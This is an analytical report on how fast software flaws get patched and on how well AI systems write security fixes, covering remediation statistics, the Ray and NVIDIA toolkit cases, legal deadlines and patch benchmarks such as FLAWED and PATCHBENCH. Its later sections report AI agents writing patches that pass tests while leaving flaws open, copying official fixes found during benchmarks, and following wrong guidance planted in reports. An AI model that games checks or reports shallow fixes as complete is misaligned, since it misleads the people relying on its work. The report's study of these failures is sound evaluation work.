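Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, supplied data for Verizon's study and published its own analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). The analysis draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations, each representing one KEV flaw on one machine. In 2025, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days, and organisations had closed 91% of the year's records by the end of the observation period.

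Verizon and Qualys probably report such different figures because they are counting different things. Suppose a company finds a flaw on 100 laptops, patches 60 of them within 9 days and 98 within 43 days, and loses track of the last two. It has patched 98% of its machines, but a count by flaw would still list this one as open, and an attacker needs only one of the two unpatched laptops to exploit it.

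The 9-day median also leaves out every record that is still open. Qualys's survival curve includes them. It gives the share of records still open at various times after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue:

| Days after listing | Flaws listed in 2024 | Flaws listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

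The 9% in the last row is about 47 million records. Closures had almost stopped by then, with the open share falling only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. Qualys blames old systems, unclear ownership and restrictions on when staff may make changes. Some of these flaws will probably stay open until the affected machines are retired.

Leaving out the open records can greatly understate how long vulnerabilities stay open. The main part of Qualys's report, first published in March 2026, puts the share still open after 90 days at about 12%. The appendix, which Qualys added after Verizon's report came out, puts it at 20.6% after 91 days. The gap is about what we would expect if the March figure covered only records that were eventually closed. Twelve per cent of the 480 million closed records is about 58 million, and adding the 47 million that never closed makes 105 million, or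 20% of the total.

The same problem affects one of Qualys's main conclusions. The average time from detection to closure fell from 32 days to 23.6 in 2025, and Qualys infers that defenders worked as fast as ever but had too much to do. However, the average excludes unfinished repairs, and more of the slowest repairs were unfinished in 2025. The steady 9-day median is better evidence, since a few very slow repairs hardly change it.

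The workload grew. Qualys counted 296 million records in 2024 and 527 million in 2025. It says that some of the long-term growth comes from wider coverage of its customers' systems, so these totals don't measure how quickly flaws are increasing worldwide. But Verizon also found that the median organisation had 50% more KEV flaws to patch than the year before.

In each of the four years, about 60% of records were still open a week after detection. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Verizon's suggestion that there may be a "speed of light", a limit on how fast repair can go when it depends on human approval. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated repair, and concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. The first-week figure has barely moved despite better tools and more pressure, but the data don't show how many of the unpatched machines an automated system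 could safely patch. Some of the causes of delay that Qualys itself lists, such as old systems and unclear ownership, would remain even with automated repair.

Some organisations do much better. In 2025, they closed 63.7 million records before CISA had listed the flaws, by acting on earlier signs that attackers would use them. That was 30% more than in 2024, but the share of the total fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

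### How soon do attackers arrive?

Attackers now break into organisations most often by exploiting a vulnerability, according to Verizon's data, which attributes 31% of breaches to this method and 13% to stolen or misused credentials. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found a similar share (32%) in the intrusions it investigated in 2025.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers started, on average, before the patch came out. Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

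This mean covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are a small minority of all flaws. A few extreme cases can also pull it down. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, although defenders had 10 days to patch nine of the ten. Qualys lists one real extreme, a Windows flaw that attackers were using 182 days before it became public.

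In Qualys's sample of 52 prominent flaws, attackers exploited 26 before public disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. Defenders had some warning for the other 23, but in about 17 of those cases the average repair still came after the first exploit. Qualys chose flaws with complete timelines, so the sample probably favours those that attracted a lot of attention.

Fast patching can't prevent an attack that happens before the patch exists, but it can still protect owners whom the attackers haven't reached. Time to exploitation is measured up to the first known victim anywhere in the world, whereas time to repair is measured for every owner. With the file-compression program WinRAR, attackers had a working exploit 110 days before disclosure, and organisations then took 137 days on average to repair the flaw. Qualys adds these together to get 247 days of exposure, which is a fair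 description of how long a typical copy was open to attack, although most owners weren't under attack for all of that time.

CISA needs evidence of an attack before it adds a flaw to KEV, so a listing also comes later than the first exploitation. The delay seems to be shrinking. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time to a listing, presumably counted from the flaw's publication, fell from 8.5 days to 5.

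| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| −7 days, mean (Kutscher) | Patch released | First known exploitation |
| 5 days, median (Rapid7) | Probably publication of the flaw | CISA lists the flaw |
| 9 days, median (Qualys) | Flaw detected on a machine | Flaw closed on that machine |
| 13 days, median (Qualys) | CISA lists the flaw | Flaw closed on that machine |
| 43 days, median (Verizon) | Not defined in the executive summary | Organisation has fully resolved the flaw |
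| 14 days, median (Kutscher) | Intruder gets in | Somebody notices |

The 50-day difference between −7 and 43 isn't a reliable measure of attackers' head start, because −7 is a mean and 43 is a median, the figures cover different sets of flaws, and they may count from different events. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* mistakenly calls Verizon's 43 days a mean. The distinction matters because the two can differ widely. In Qualys's data for 2025, the mean time from detection to closure was more than twice the median.

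The last row of the table matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher reports that one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days and often survived both reboots and normal clean-up. An owner who patches on day 43 may be doing so long after the damage began.

### What does AI discovery do to the queue?

All of these repair figures describe 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest AI models, which have since added many flaws to those waiting to be fixed.

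In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure important software. According to a news report quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic also said at the time that over 99% of the flaws found were still unpatched. Many developers had only just learned of the flaws or had not yet been told, so this early figure is weak evidence of how many they will eventually fix.

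The security company Palo Alto Networks reported even larger numbers in August. According to Network World, its AI system found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Of these, 99.4% were missing from public databases, and 39.7% were of high or critical severity. The system tests each suspected flaw by attacking an isolated copy of the software, which should remove many false alarms. But the figures come from the company itself, which announced them together with a product for blocking attacks on unpatched software. Network World doesn't report how many of the flaws have been patched.

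Palo Alto also compared several models on the same code. One found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found. Another found 139, 93 of them unique to it. So a project that fixes everything one model finds may get a second long list when someone runs a different model.

A team that can fix 100 flaws a month keeps up if it receives 90. If better tools for finding flaws raise the number it receives to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year. If the team fixes the oldest first, a new flaw will then wait six months, and one that arrives a year later will wait twelve. Every flaw still gets fixed eventually, but the wait keeps growing, so no fixed deadline holds for all of them. If the team instead fixes the most serious first, and at least 100 serious ones arrive each month, it never reaches the others.

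Backlogs form in two places, since developers have to write each patch before owners can install it. Volunteers are under the most pressure. The Center for Internet Security says that backlogs have forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws found in open-source software. Many of the reports sent to curl were written by AI and described flaws that didn't exist, and these take up the same limited attention as real ones.

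Public databases are also struggling to keep up. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 263% increase in submissions to the public catalogue between 2020 and 2025, which led NIST to change how it runs its National Vulnerability Database. Under the changes NIST announced in April 2026, the database still lists every flaw (the paper says it will list only certain ones), but NIST's analysts give priority to flaws that attackers are exploiting, those in software the federal government uses, and those in critical software. Other entries may never get NIST's analysis, such as a severity score or a list of affected versions.

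Many scanning tools use that analysis to match flaws to the software in an inventory, so owners may depend on it more than they realise. The version data for Langflow 1.8.2 wrongly indicated that owners were safe, and if such data is missing, owners could get no warning.

### Ray: a flaw that its developers disputed

Ray is an open-source system that spreads AI work, such as training a model, over many machines. Anyone who can reach its job interface can send it a program, and Ray will run it. In 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray, including this one, now listed as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed the other four but disputed this one because Ray is meant to run other people's code and its documentation told owners to use it only inside a network they control.

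Many owners put it on the open internet anyway. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting such systems since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They broke into hundreds of clusters (groups of machines working together), where they stole passwords and keys and used the expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the dispute helped the attackers, because some scanning tools didn't report a flaw that the developer disputed.

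In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0. This time the attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, far more than in 2024, though these weren't necessarily compromised. Ray 2.52, released around the same time, let owners require a secret token from anyone submitting a job, but they had to turn this on themselves.

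Anyscale reasonably argued that a system that runs code on request isn't faulty when it does so, but exposing it lets any stranger control the machine. For more than two years there was no patch to install, so the usual measures of repair time don't apply to this flaw. Owners could have closed it in an afternoon with a firewall rule if they had known they needed one. Requiring the token by default, as Langflow now does with sign-in, would have protected people who never read the documentation.

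### NVIDIA's toolkit: a first fix that was incomplete

In the second case, the owners patched on time. Cloud companies often run AI programs in containers, packages that share a machine but are supposed to stay isolated from it and from each other. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the machine's graphics processors.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that a malicious container could exploit a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, to reach the host machine's files. On a server shared by several customers, that could expose the other customers' data and models. The flaw was a timing error that let an attacker change where a file location led after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it.

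NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 in September 2024. Wiz then found a way around it. NVIDIA gave the bypass its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. In April, the security company Trend Micro published its own analysis of how the first patch was incomplete.

An owner who installed the September patch on the first day was still exposed to much the same attack for more than four months. A scanner that compares version numbers would have marked CVE-2024-0132 as closed, and statistics like Qualys's would have counted the repair as very fast. Such statistics measure how quickly owners install patches, so they miss patches that don't fully work.

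### What deadlines does the law set?

In the United States, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, as of 2022 Binding Operational Directive 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to deal with each flaw newly added to the KEV catalogue. Companies may follow the catalogue voluntarily. In Qualys's data, which come from many kinds of organisations, 35% of records were still open after four weeks, twice the time the directive allowed.

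A deadline of this type starts only when CISA lists a flaw, which happens only after attackers have exploited it. It doesn't limit how long an agency may leave a flaw unpatched if the flaw isn't known to have been exploited. It also doesn't cover the months or years before anyone found the flaw.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

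Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, and provide security updates free of charge in most cases. The Act requires them to fix flaws "without delay" but gives no number of days. The 14-day limit for the final report starts only once a fix or another measure exists, so a manufacturer could meet every reporting deadline while its customers wait months for a patch.

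The Act also doesn't oblige customers to install the patches they receive. It calls for automatic security updates by default where appropriate, which should help more with phones and home routers than with factories and hospitals, where owners have good reasons to control when a machine restarts. Volunteers who develop open-source software without a commercial purpose are largely exempt, although commercial products often contain their code.

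Support also ends while many devices are still in use. If a manufacturer promised only five years of support, a flaw discovered in year eight may never get a patch. Attackers like such devices, especially the routers and remote-access equipment at the edge of a network, which often can't run security software. In February 2026, CISA issued a separate directive, BOD 26-02, that requires federal agencies to find and replace unsupported edge devices. Private owners have no such requirement and may not know how old their equipment is.

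Hardware flaws such as Spectre are even harder to fix. The law can require a manufacturer to respond, but a new chip could take years to design and would protect only the people who buy it.

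## How well can AI systems write security fixes?

AI companies now offer systems that write security patches, which might shrink backlogs of unfixed flaws. Published success rates range from 26% to 97%, partly because testers disagree about what counts as a fix.

### How does automatic repair work?

The system first reproduces the failure, usually with a proof of concept, which is an input that makes the program crash or do something forbidden. It then finds the cause, changes the code, rebuilds the program, and reruns the proof of concept along with the program's ordinary tests. If everything passes, it hands the patch to a reviewer or installs it. Meta (2025) divides the repair of crashes found by fuzzing into much the same steps and suggests that a language model can automate them.

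Finding the cause of a crash can be difficult because the program may fail far from the mistake. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a program and then runs the result on a virtual machine. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, a wrong number in the compiler left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

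The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the virtual machine had crashed. The proof of concept stopped working, so the patch passed the usual test. However, a similar operation on arrays still caused the illegal read, and the program silently produced wrong results for some inputs that didn't crash it.

### Repairing a program under attack

A system that repairs a program under attack has to act before the exploit finishes, whereas a developer repairing source code has time to test the change before anyone runs it. Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that the system must also determine which of the program's data the attack has already corrupted.

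One of the best-known attempts is ClearView, which Jeff Perkins, Martin Rinard and colleagues presented in 2009. It patched running Windows programs without their source code. ClearView monitored a program during normal use and learned rules that always held, for example that a certain value was never negative. When it detected an attack, it looked for rules the attack had broken and generated patches that forced them to hold again. It then tried the patches on the running program and kept the one that worked best.

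An outside team used ten different exploits to attack a copy of Firefox protected by ClearView. ClearView blocked all ten and found patches for seven that let the browser keep running. This was impressive for 2009, but ClearView could only infer the developers' intentions from the program's past behaviour, so, like the STEM prototype, it risked keeping a program running in an unsafe state.

In 2016, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven machines had to find flaws in compiled programs, patch their own copies and attack their opponents' copies without human help. A machine lost points if its patch slowed or broke a program, and installing a patch took the program offline for a round. Mayhem won even though it stopped working properly partway through. The organisers wrote the programs for the contest and ran them on a stripped-down operating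 system with seven system calls, so they were much easier to analyse than a real browser or server.

Language models made it practical to attempt fixes to ordinary source code, though early results were modest. Meta cites a Google system that fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's own collection.

### What did the AI Cyber Challenge show?

DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and seven finalist systems had to find and patch them without human help. A patch counted if the program still built, passed its tests and no longer crashed on the inputs known to crash it. A successful patch earned more points than finding the flaw.

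Shen and colleagues reported 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, or 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted and supplied patches for 11.

DARPA reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost an average of about $152 per task. A task was a project, or a change to a project, that a system had to examine, so $152 isn't the cost of one patch. For comparison, Shen and colleagues cite a figure that software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021. The 52 days cover a vendor's whole process, whereas the 45 minutes cover only the time until a system submitted its patch.

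Justin Cappos, who helped develop the contest's format, said in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that the tools did better than expected at finding and patching complex flaws.

The contest's automatic checks may have let some bad patches through. Shen and colleagues cite a study of patches written by Team Atlanta's winning system and by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Between 16% and 38% of those patches were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. If the same range applied to the 43 patched flaws, only about 27 to 36 would have a correct patch.

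### What do the companies report?

In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that it said had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. CodeMender uses Google's Gemini models with a debugger, fuzzing and other analysis tools, and a second model criticises each proposed change. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, so the 72 fixes exclude any they rejected. CodeMender's success rate cannot be calculated without the number of rejected patches.

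CodeMender can also make family repairs. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that let the compiler insert checks that memory accesses stay within bounds. These checks can stop buffer overflows in the annotated code, including ones that nobody has found.

OpenAI announced its own agent, Aardvark (later Codex Security), in the same month. Aardvark read a project's code, worked out what the program needed to protect, and examined each new change. It tried to trigger a suspected flaw in an isolated copy, then attached a patch for a person to approve. OpenAI said that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in its test projects. That figure doesn't measure how well Aardvark fixed them.

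OpenAI now uses Codex Security in Project Daybreak, its wider security programme. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes one part of the programme, in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits worked full-time on 19 open-source projects with Codex and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI reported hundreds of security issues and dozens of patches that the projects had merged into their code.

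Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged patches in June, including new tests, scanning tools and features that maintainers had wanted, so fewer than 37 may have closed vulnerabilities. The results also depended on full-time specialists, which most volunteer projects don't have.

OpenAI has also reported a much larger run on the Linux kernel. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws that could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. OpenAI put the cost of using the model at $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. This doesn't include the time kernel developers need to review the patches, which would take one person almost 24 working weeks at an hour per patch.

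Microsoft uses an internal system of many agents to search its cloud services for combinations of weaknesses that a review of one component would miss. For example, one service may trust another too much, an access token may allow more than it needs to, and an internal interface may be open to a neighbouring network. Together, these weaknesses could give an attacker a way in. The system recommends fixes, and engineers check and implement them. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings as genuine, but it gives no success rate for the fixes.

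All of these companies reported on their own systems, and in each case people reviewed the fixes before they took effect. Their figures are evidence that AI can help experts fix real flaws, but they don't show how often an unreviewed patch would be right.

### What happened when 1Password tested two models?

In August 2026, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write security fixes. The paper is by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of Off-by-1 Labs, the new research unit of the security company 1Password. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

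They chose six serious flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging server ActiveMQ, the AI programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Each official fix had to change several files, functions or paths through the code. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that models may have seen the solutions to older flaws in training, which would make them look better at patching than they are.

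The models either wrote a patch in one go, revised it with the help of a validation tool, or explored the code freely. The researchers combined these three conditions with nine prompts for each flaw, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. They repeated every combination 20 times, for 540 attempts per model on each flaw and 6,480 in all. They then excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch.

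1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% met this standard. The researchers had expected more than 67%.

Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid inputs as well as malicious ones. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, a Japanese news report, says 51.5% left the original flaw open and 4.5% introduced a new one, with some counted in both groups.

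The models often blocked the route used in the proof of concept but missed a neighbouring route to the same flaw, or related code in another file. Of the 26% of patches that closed the flaw, more than a third were fragile. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts the share of all patches that fixed the flaw robustly at 17%. In Spring AI, for example, a component that evaluates expressions could run an attacker's code. Both models often altered certain characters in the input so that the known attack failed, but another input might still reach the component. The correct fix was to replace it with a restricted version.

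According to HeadTopics, 24.7% of patches were clean when models had no guidance on the fix, but only 7.4% were when models received a plausible but wrong suggestion. Some models followed the suggestion even after their own tools had returned evidence against it. This is a risk for any automated system that passes reports from strangers straight to a model. Even when all the information was correct, 1Password reports a success rate of only 31%.

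### How reliable are 1Password's figures?

The model that wrote each patch graded it without access to its earlier conversation, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the paper's finding that the automatic grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time.

The post also describes an error in the model answer that graders used for "Copy Fail", the kernel flaw. The model answer was the Linux developers' original official fix, which contained a small counting mistake that the developers corrected in the next change to the code. Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same mistake, and the graders caught it in only 24. If the other 224 also counted as adding a vulnerability, the overall share of patches that did so would rise from 4.5% to about 8%.

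For Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code without removing it. The graders marked many of these as clean. So although the post calls 1Password's report false, the post's two most detailed examples suggest that the models did worse than 1Password reported. The graders' low agreement with human reviewers means they may also have rejected some good patches, so 26% is best read as a rough estimate.

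Reported success rates with correct guidance also differ. flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the paper, while 1Password gives 31%. The two figures may cover different prompts or use different definitions of success. Both sources give about 15% for wrong guidance, so the finding that wrong guidance lowers the success rate is more certain than the size of the drop.

The study also did not compare the AI systems with humans. De Wachter and colleagues cite research in which about 6% of publicly reported security patches later needed another patch. That figure includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, in patches that had already passed whatever review the projects required. The Copy Fail correction shows that human experts also get fixes wrong.

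Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that all three FLAWED authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet. Hussain is also a former Trail of Bits employee. *FLAWED* criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, and Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Hussain argues that the paper ignored earlier academic work and used the term "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry.

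1Password acknowledges in its updated account feedback that its test conditions may have limited the models. It has also released all 6,480 patches so others can regrade them.

### Why do the results differ so much?

Shen and colleagues show that an AI system's measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as a successful patch. They first gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running the newer GPT-5.6 Sol model, 300 known flaws from an existing test called SEC-bench. The agent succeeded on 97.3% of them when a patch only had to stop one proof of concept.

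They then built a harder test, PATCHBENCH, with 213 tasks from 32 real projects. They picked flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, moved old flaws into newer versions of the code, and altered the surrounding code so that a model couldn't just repeat a memorised fix. They tested eleven agents, including the top three from the AI Cyber Challenge. The best three still stopped over 97% of the original crashes. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches also had to stop related crashes, and to roughly half when the program also had to behave correctly on normal inputs.

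| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | At least one of seven systems produced an accepted patch | 43 of 63 planted flaws |
| SEC-bench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | One known crash stopped | 97.3% of 300 tasks |
| PATCHBENCH, best three agents | Related crashes stopped and normal behaviour was correct | About half of 213 tasks |
| FLAWED | Every known route closed, with no unwanted change in behaviour | 26.0% of 6,080 patches |

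News reports on FLAWED had the same problem. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives the success rate as 47%, which seems to include patches that closed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour. Whether such a change is acceptable depends on the circumstances. The owner of a server under attack might accept a patch that rejects a few valid inputs, while the developers of a programming language probably wouldn't.

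The contest and 1Password also counted successes differently. DARPA's total of 43 includes every flaw that any of the seven systems patched, whereas 1Password graded each attempt separately. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, seven attempts would produce at least one good patch about 88% of the time. At 1Password's average cost of $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt, all seven would cost less than $20. But real attempts aren't independent, since models tend to fail repeatedly on the same difficult flaw. The owner would also have to work out which patches were good, and 1Password's costs don't include that work.

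The flaws also differed in difficulty. 1Password chose ones that needed complicated fixes, while the contest's organisers planted a broader mix. 1Password's results are therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems fix simple flaws, such as a missing length check that a developer could add in one line.

The contest systems also had much more support. Their teams had spent up to two years combining models with fuzzers and other tools, and the scoring gave them a reason to hold back doubtful patches. 1Password mostly used the coding agents' default settings, limited their spending, and sometimes misled them on purpose. But it told them about the flaw at the start, while the contest systems had to find flaws themselves.

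### What have newer models changed?

CyberScoop notes that 1Password didn't test Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol, which their makers say are considerably better at security work. Shen and colleagues' results with Sol suggest that newer models have become very good at stopping a known crash, but are less dependable at finding its cause. On SEC-bench, 81% of Sol's patches changed a function listed in the crash report. Developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the listed functions, but in 64% of these cases Sol still changed a listed function and passed the test.

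Some of the apparent progress may also come from agents memorising known fixes. When Shen and colleagues tested agents on SEC-bench, an average of 25% of each agent's patches closely resembled the developers' historical fixes. This doesn't prove memorisation, since a simple flaw may have only one obvious fix, but high scores on old flaws are weak evidence of how well agents can fix new ones.

More computing time didn't help agents solve the hardest problems. All 11 agents failed the same 67 of the 213 PATCHBENCH tasks, and performance levelled off well before the limit of five times the normal budget.

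In response to 1Password, Anthropic said that models now generate patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running the program instead of just reading the code, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode similarly told CyberScoop that he would treat an AI-written patch like any other change a team has to review, preferably with a first check by a different tool from the one that wrote it.

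An incomplete patch can also help attackers find other flaws. De Wachter and colleagues search projects' histories for security fixes that added a check in one place but left similar code nearby unprotected. They run the search on three desktop-sized machines and report the flaws they find to developers, but an attacker could run the same search. The person who found CVE-2026-33017 in Langflow also started from an old fix.

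## How can an update be shown to remove the flaw and keep earlier fixes?

An incomplete patch can pass every test its developer runs. For example, suppose a web server stores each user's display name in 16 bytes of memory. A function called copy_name copies the name there without checking its length. A 40-byte name therefore overwrites the next 24 bytes, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take over the server. Names reach copy_name from a sign-up form and from a feature that imports names from a file.

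A researcher reports the flaw with a proof of concept that submits a 40-byte name through the form. The developer changes the form to reject any name longer than 16 bytes, but an attacker can still upload a file containing the 40-byte name.

### Does the known exploit still work?

The quickest check is to run the proof of concept again. The server rejects the name, so the patch passes. This shows only that one input no longer causes the overflow in this build. The check is still worth running, because a replay revealed that Langflow 1.8.2 remained vulnerable.

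A replay can also pass for the wrong reason. If the patched server fails to start, the exploit fails too. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system that therefore records one of three outcomes: the exploit worked, the program blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, as with a timeout or a broken build.

Some exploits work only occasionally, for example when two threads run in a particular order. If an unpatched flaw crashes the program in one run out of ten, ten replays have a 35% chance of causing no crash.

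### What do regression tests add?

Regression tests check that a program's existing functions still work. The server's tests might sign up a user called Ada and import a file of three short names. The patched server passes both tests, but the vulnerable version did too, so they can't show whether the flaw is gone.

Developers often write a new test along with a fix. A test that imports a 40-byte name would show that the import feature is still vulnerable, but a developer who thought of that test would probably have fixed the feature too. For old flaws, however, researchers can run the tests that came with the official fix on a patch written by an AI system.

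Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI-written patches for 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects (62 bugs in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++). They first confirmed that the official fix for each bug passed every check. After an AI agent wrote its own patch, they rebuilt the program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the old regression tests and finally added the developers' new tests.

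| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the old tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

For Opus 4.7, 33 of the 101 patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. Nearly all patches passed the old regression tests, including many that didn't stop the crash, so those tests were little help in spotting bad patches.

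A patch can close the flaw and still fail the developers' tests. In PHP, a programming language for websites, the range function produces a list of numbers or letters. It crashed on some mixed inputs because it compared the types of its two inputs incorrectly, and the developers corrected the comparison. Another possible patch makes the function report an error unless both inputs are text. That stops the crash and passes all of PHP's old tests, but it rejects range(9.9, '0'), which should count down from 9.9 in steps of one. The developers' new test checks for that list, so this patch fails it. The 32.7% therefore includes patches that close the flaw but break something else.

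A patch that blocks a published exploit but breaks part of a feature still has some value, because many attackers reuse published exploits, provided that the owner doesn't mark the flaw as closed and stop looking. Le and colleagues go too far when they argue that such a patch is worse than no patch because it gives false assurance.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found much the same problem with three other repair systems and 209 flaws from 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that passed the basic tests failed the developers' new ones. They also compared the patches that passed the new tests with the official fixes by hand and found that over 70% were equivalent. Some of the others were only slow or clumsy, but passing the developers' tests doesn't prove that a fix is good.

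The two studies share two authors and the PHP example, so they are not fully independent. Shen and colleagues, a separate team, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They found that checking only one proof of concept inflated agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average.

### How do benchmarks misgrade patches?

An agent's score can depend heavily on the information it receives. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, it stopped the crash for 92% of C and C++ bugs, up from 72%. The share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more patches out of 25.

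Agents sometimes found existing fixes during testing. One agent with web access fetched the official fix in its first few actions. Another searched the project's history for an earlier fix and reproduced it almost line for line, as a sensible human developer might have done. If a benchmark gives agents access to such fixes, it measures their ability to search as well as their ability to repair.

Other errors made agents look worse. One agent wrote a correct fix and also improved an existing test. Because the test file had changed, the benchmark could not insert the developers' new test into it and scored the fix as a failure. Collisions like this affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the new tests.

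They also reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Each of the five built for AI agents failed to address at least one of nine such pitfalls (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*).

Newer tests are stricter. *CWE-bench* (2026) requires agents to find a flaw as well as fix it, and counts a patch only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the program's behaviour. Agents differed in how they responded to retries, what they cost and which kinds of flaw they could handle, and a single success rate doesn't show these differences. The researchers have published 100 tasks and kept another 150 secret so that future models can't be trained on them.

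### Can the patch withstand new attacks?

Testers can look for neighbouring flaws by generating variants of the known exploit, but a clean run means little unless the variants reach every path to the dangerous code. For example, a fuzzer could send thousands of long names to the server's sign-up form and find nothing, even though the same names sent through the import feature would probably crash the server within seconds.

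P2PATCH, a system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, uses one AI agent to attack a program and another to patch it. The attacking agent builds a working exploit from a description of the flaw, and the patching agent changes the program until that exploit fails. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. The system saves every exploit that works. At the end, it runs them all against the final version of the program and rejects the patch if any of them works again.

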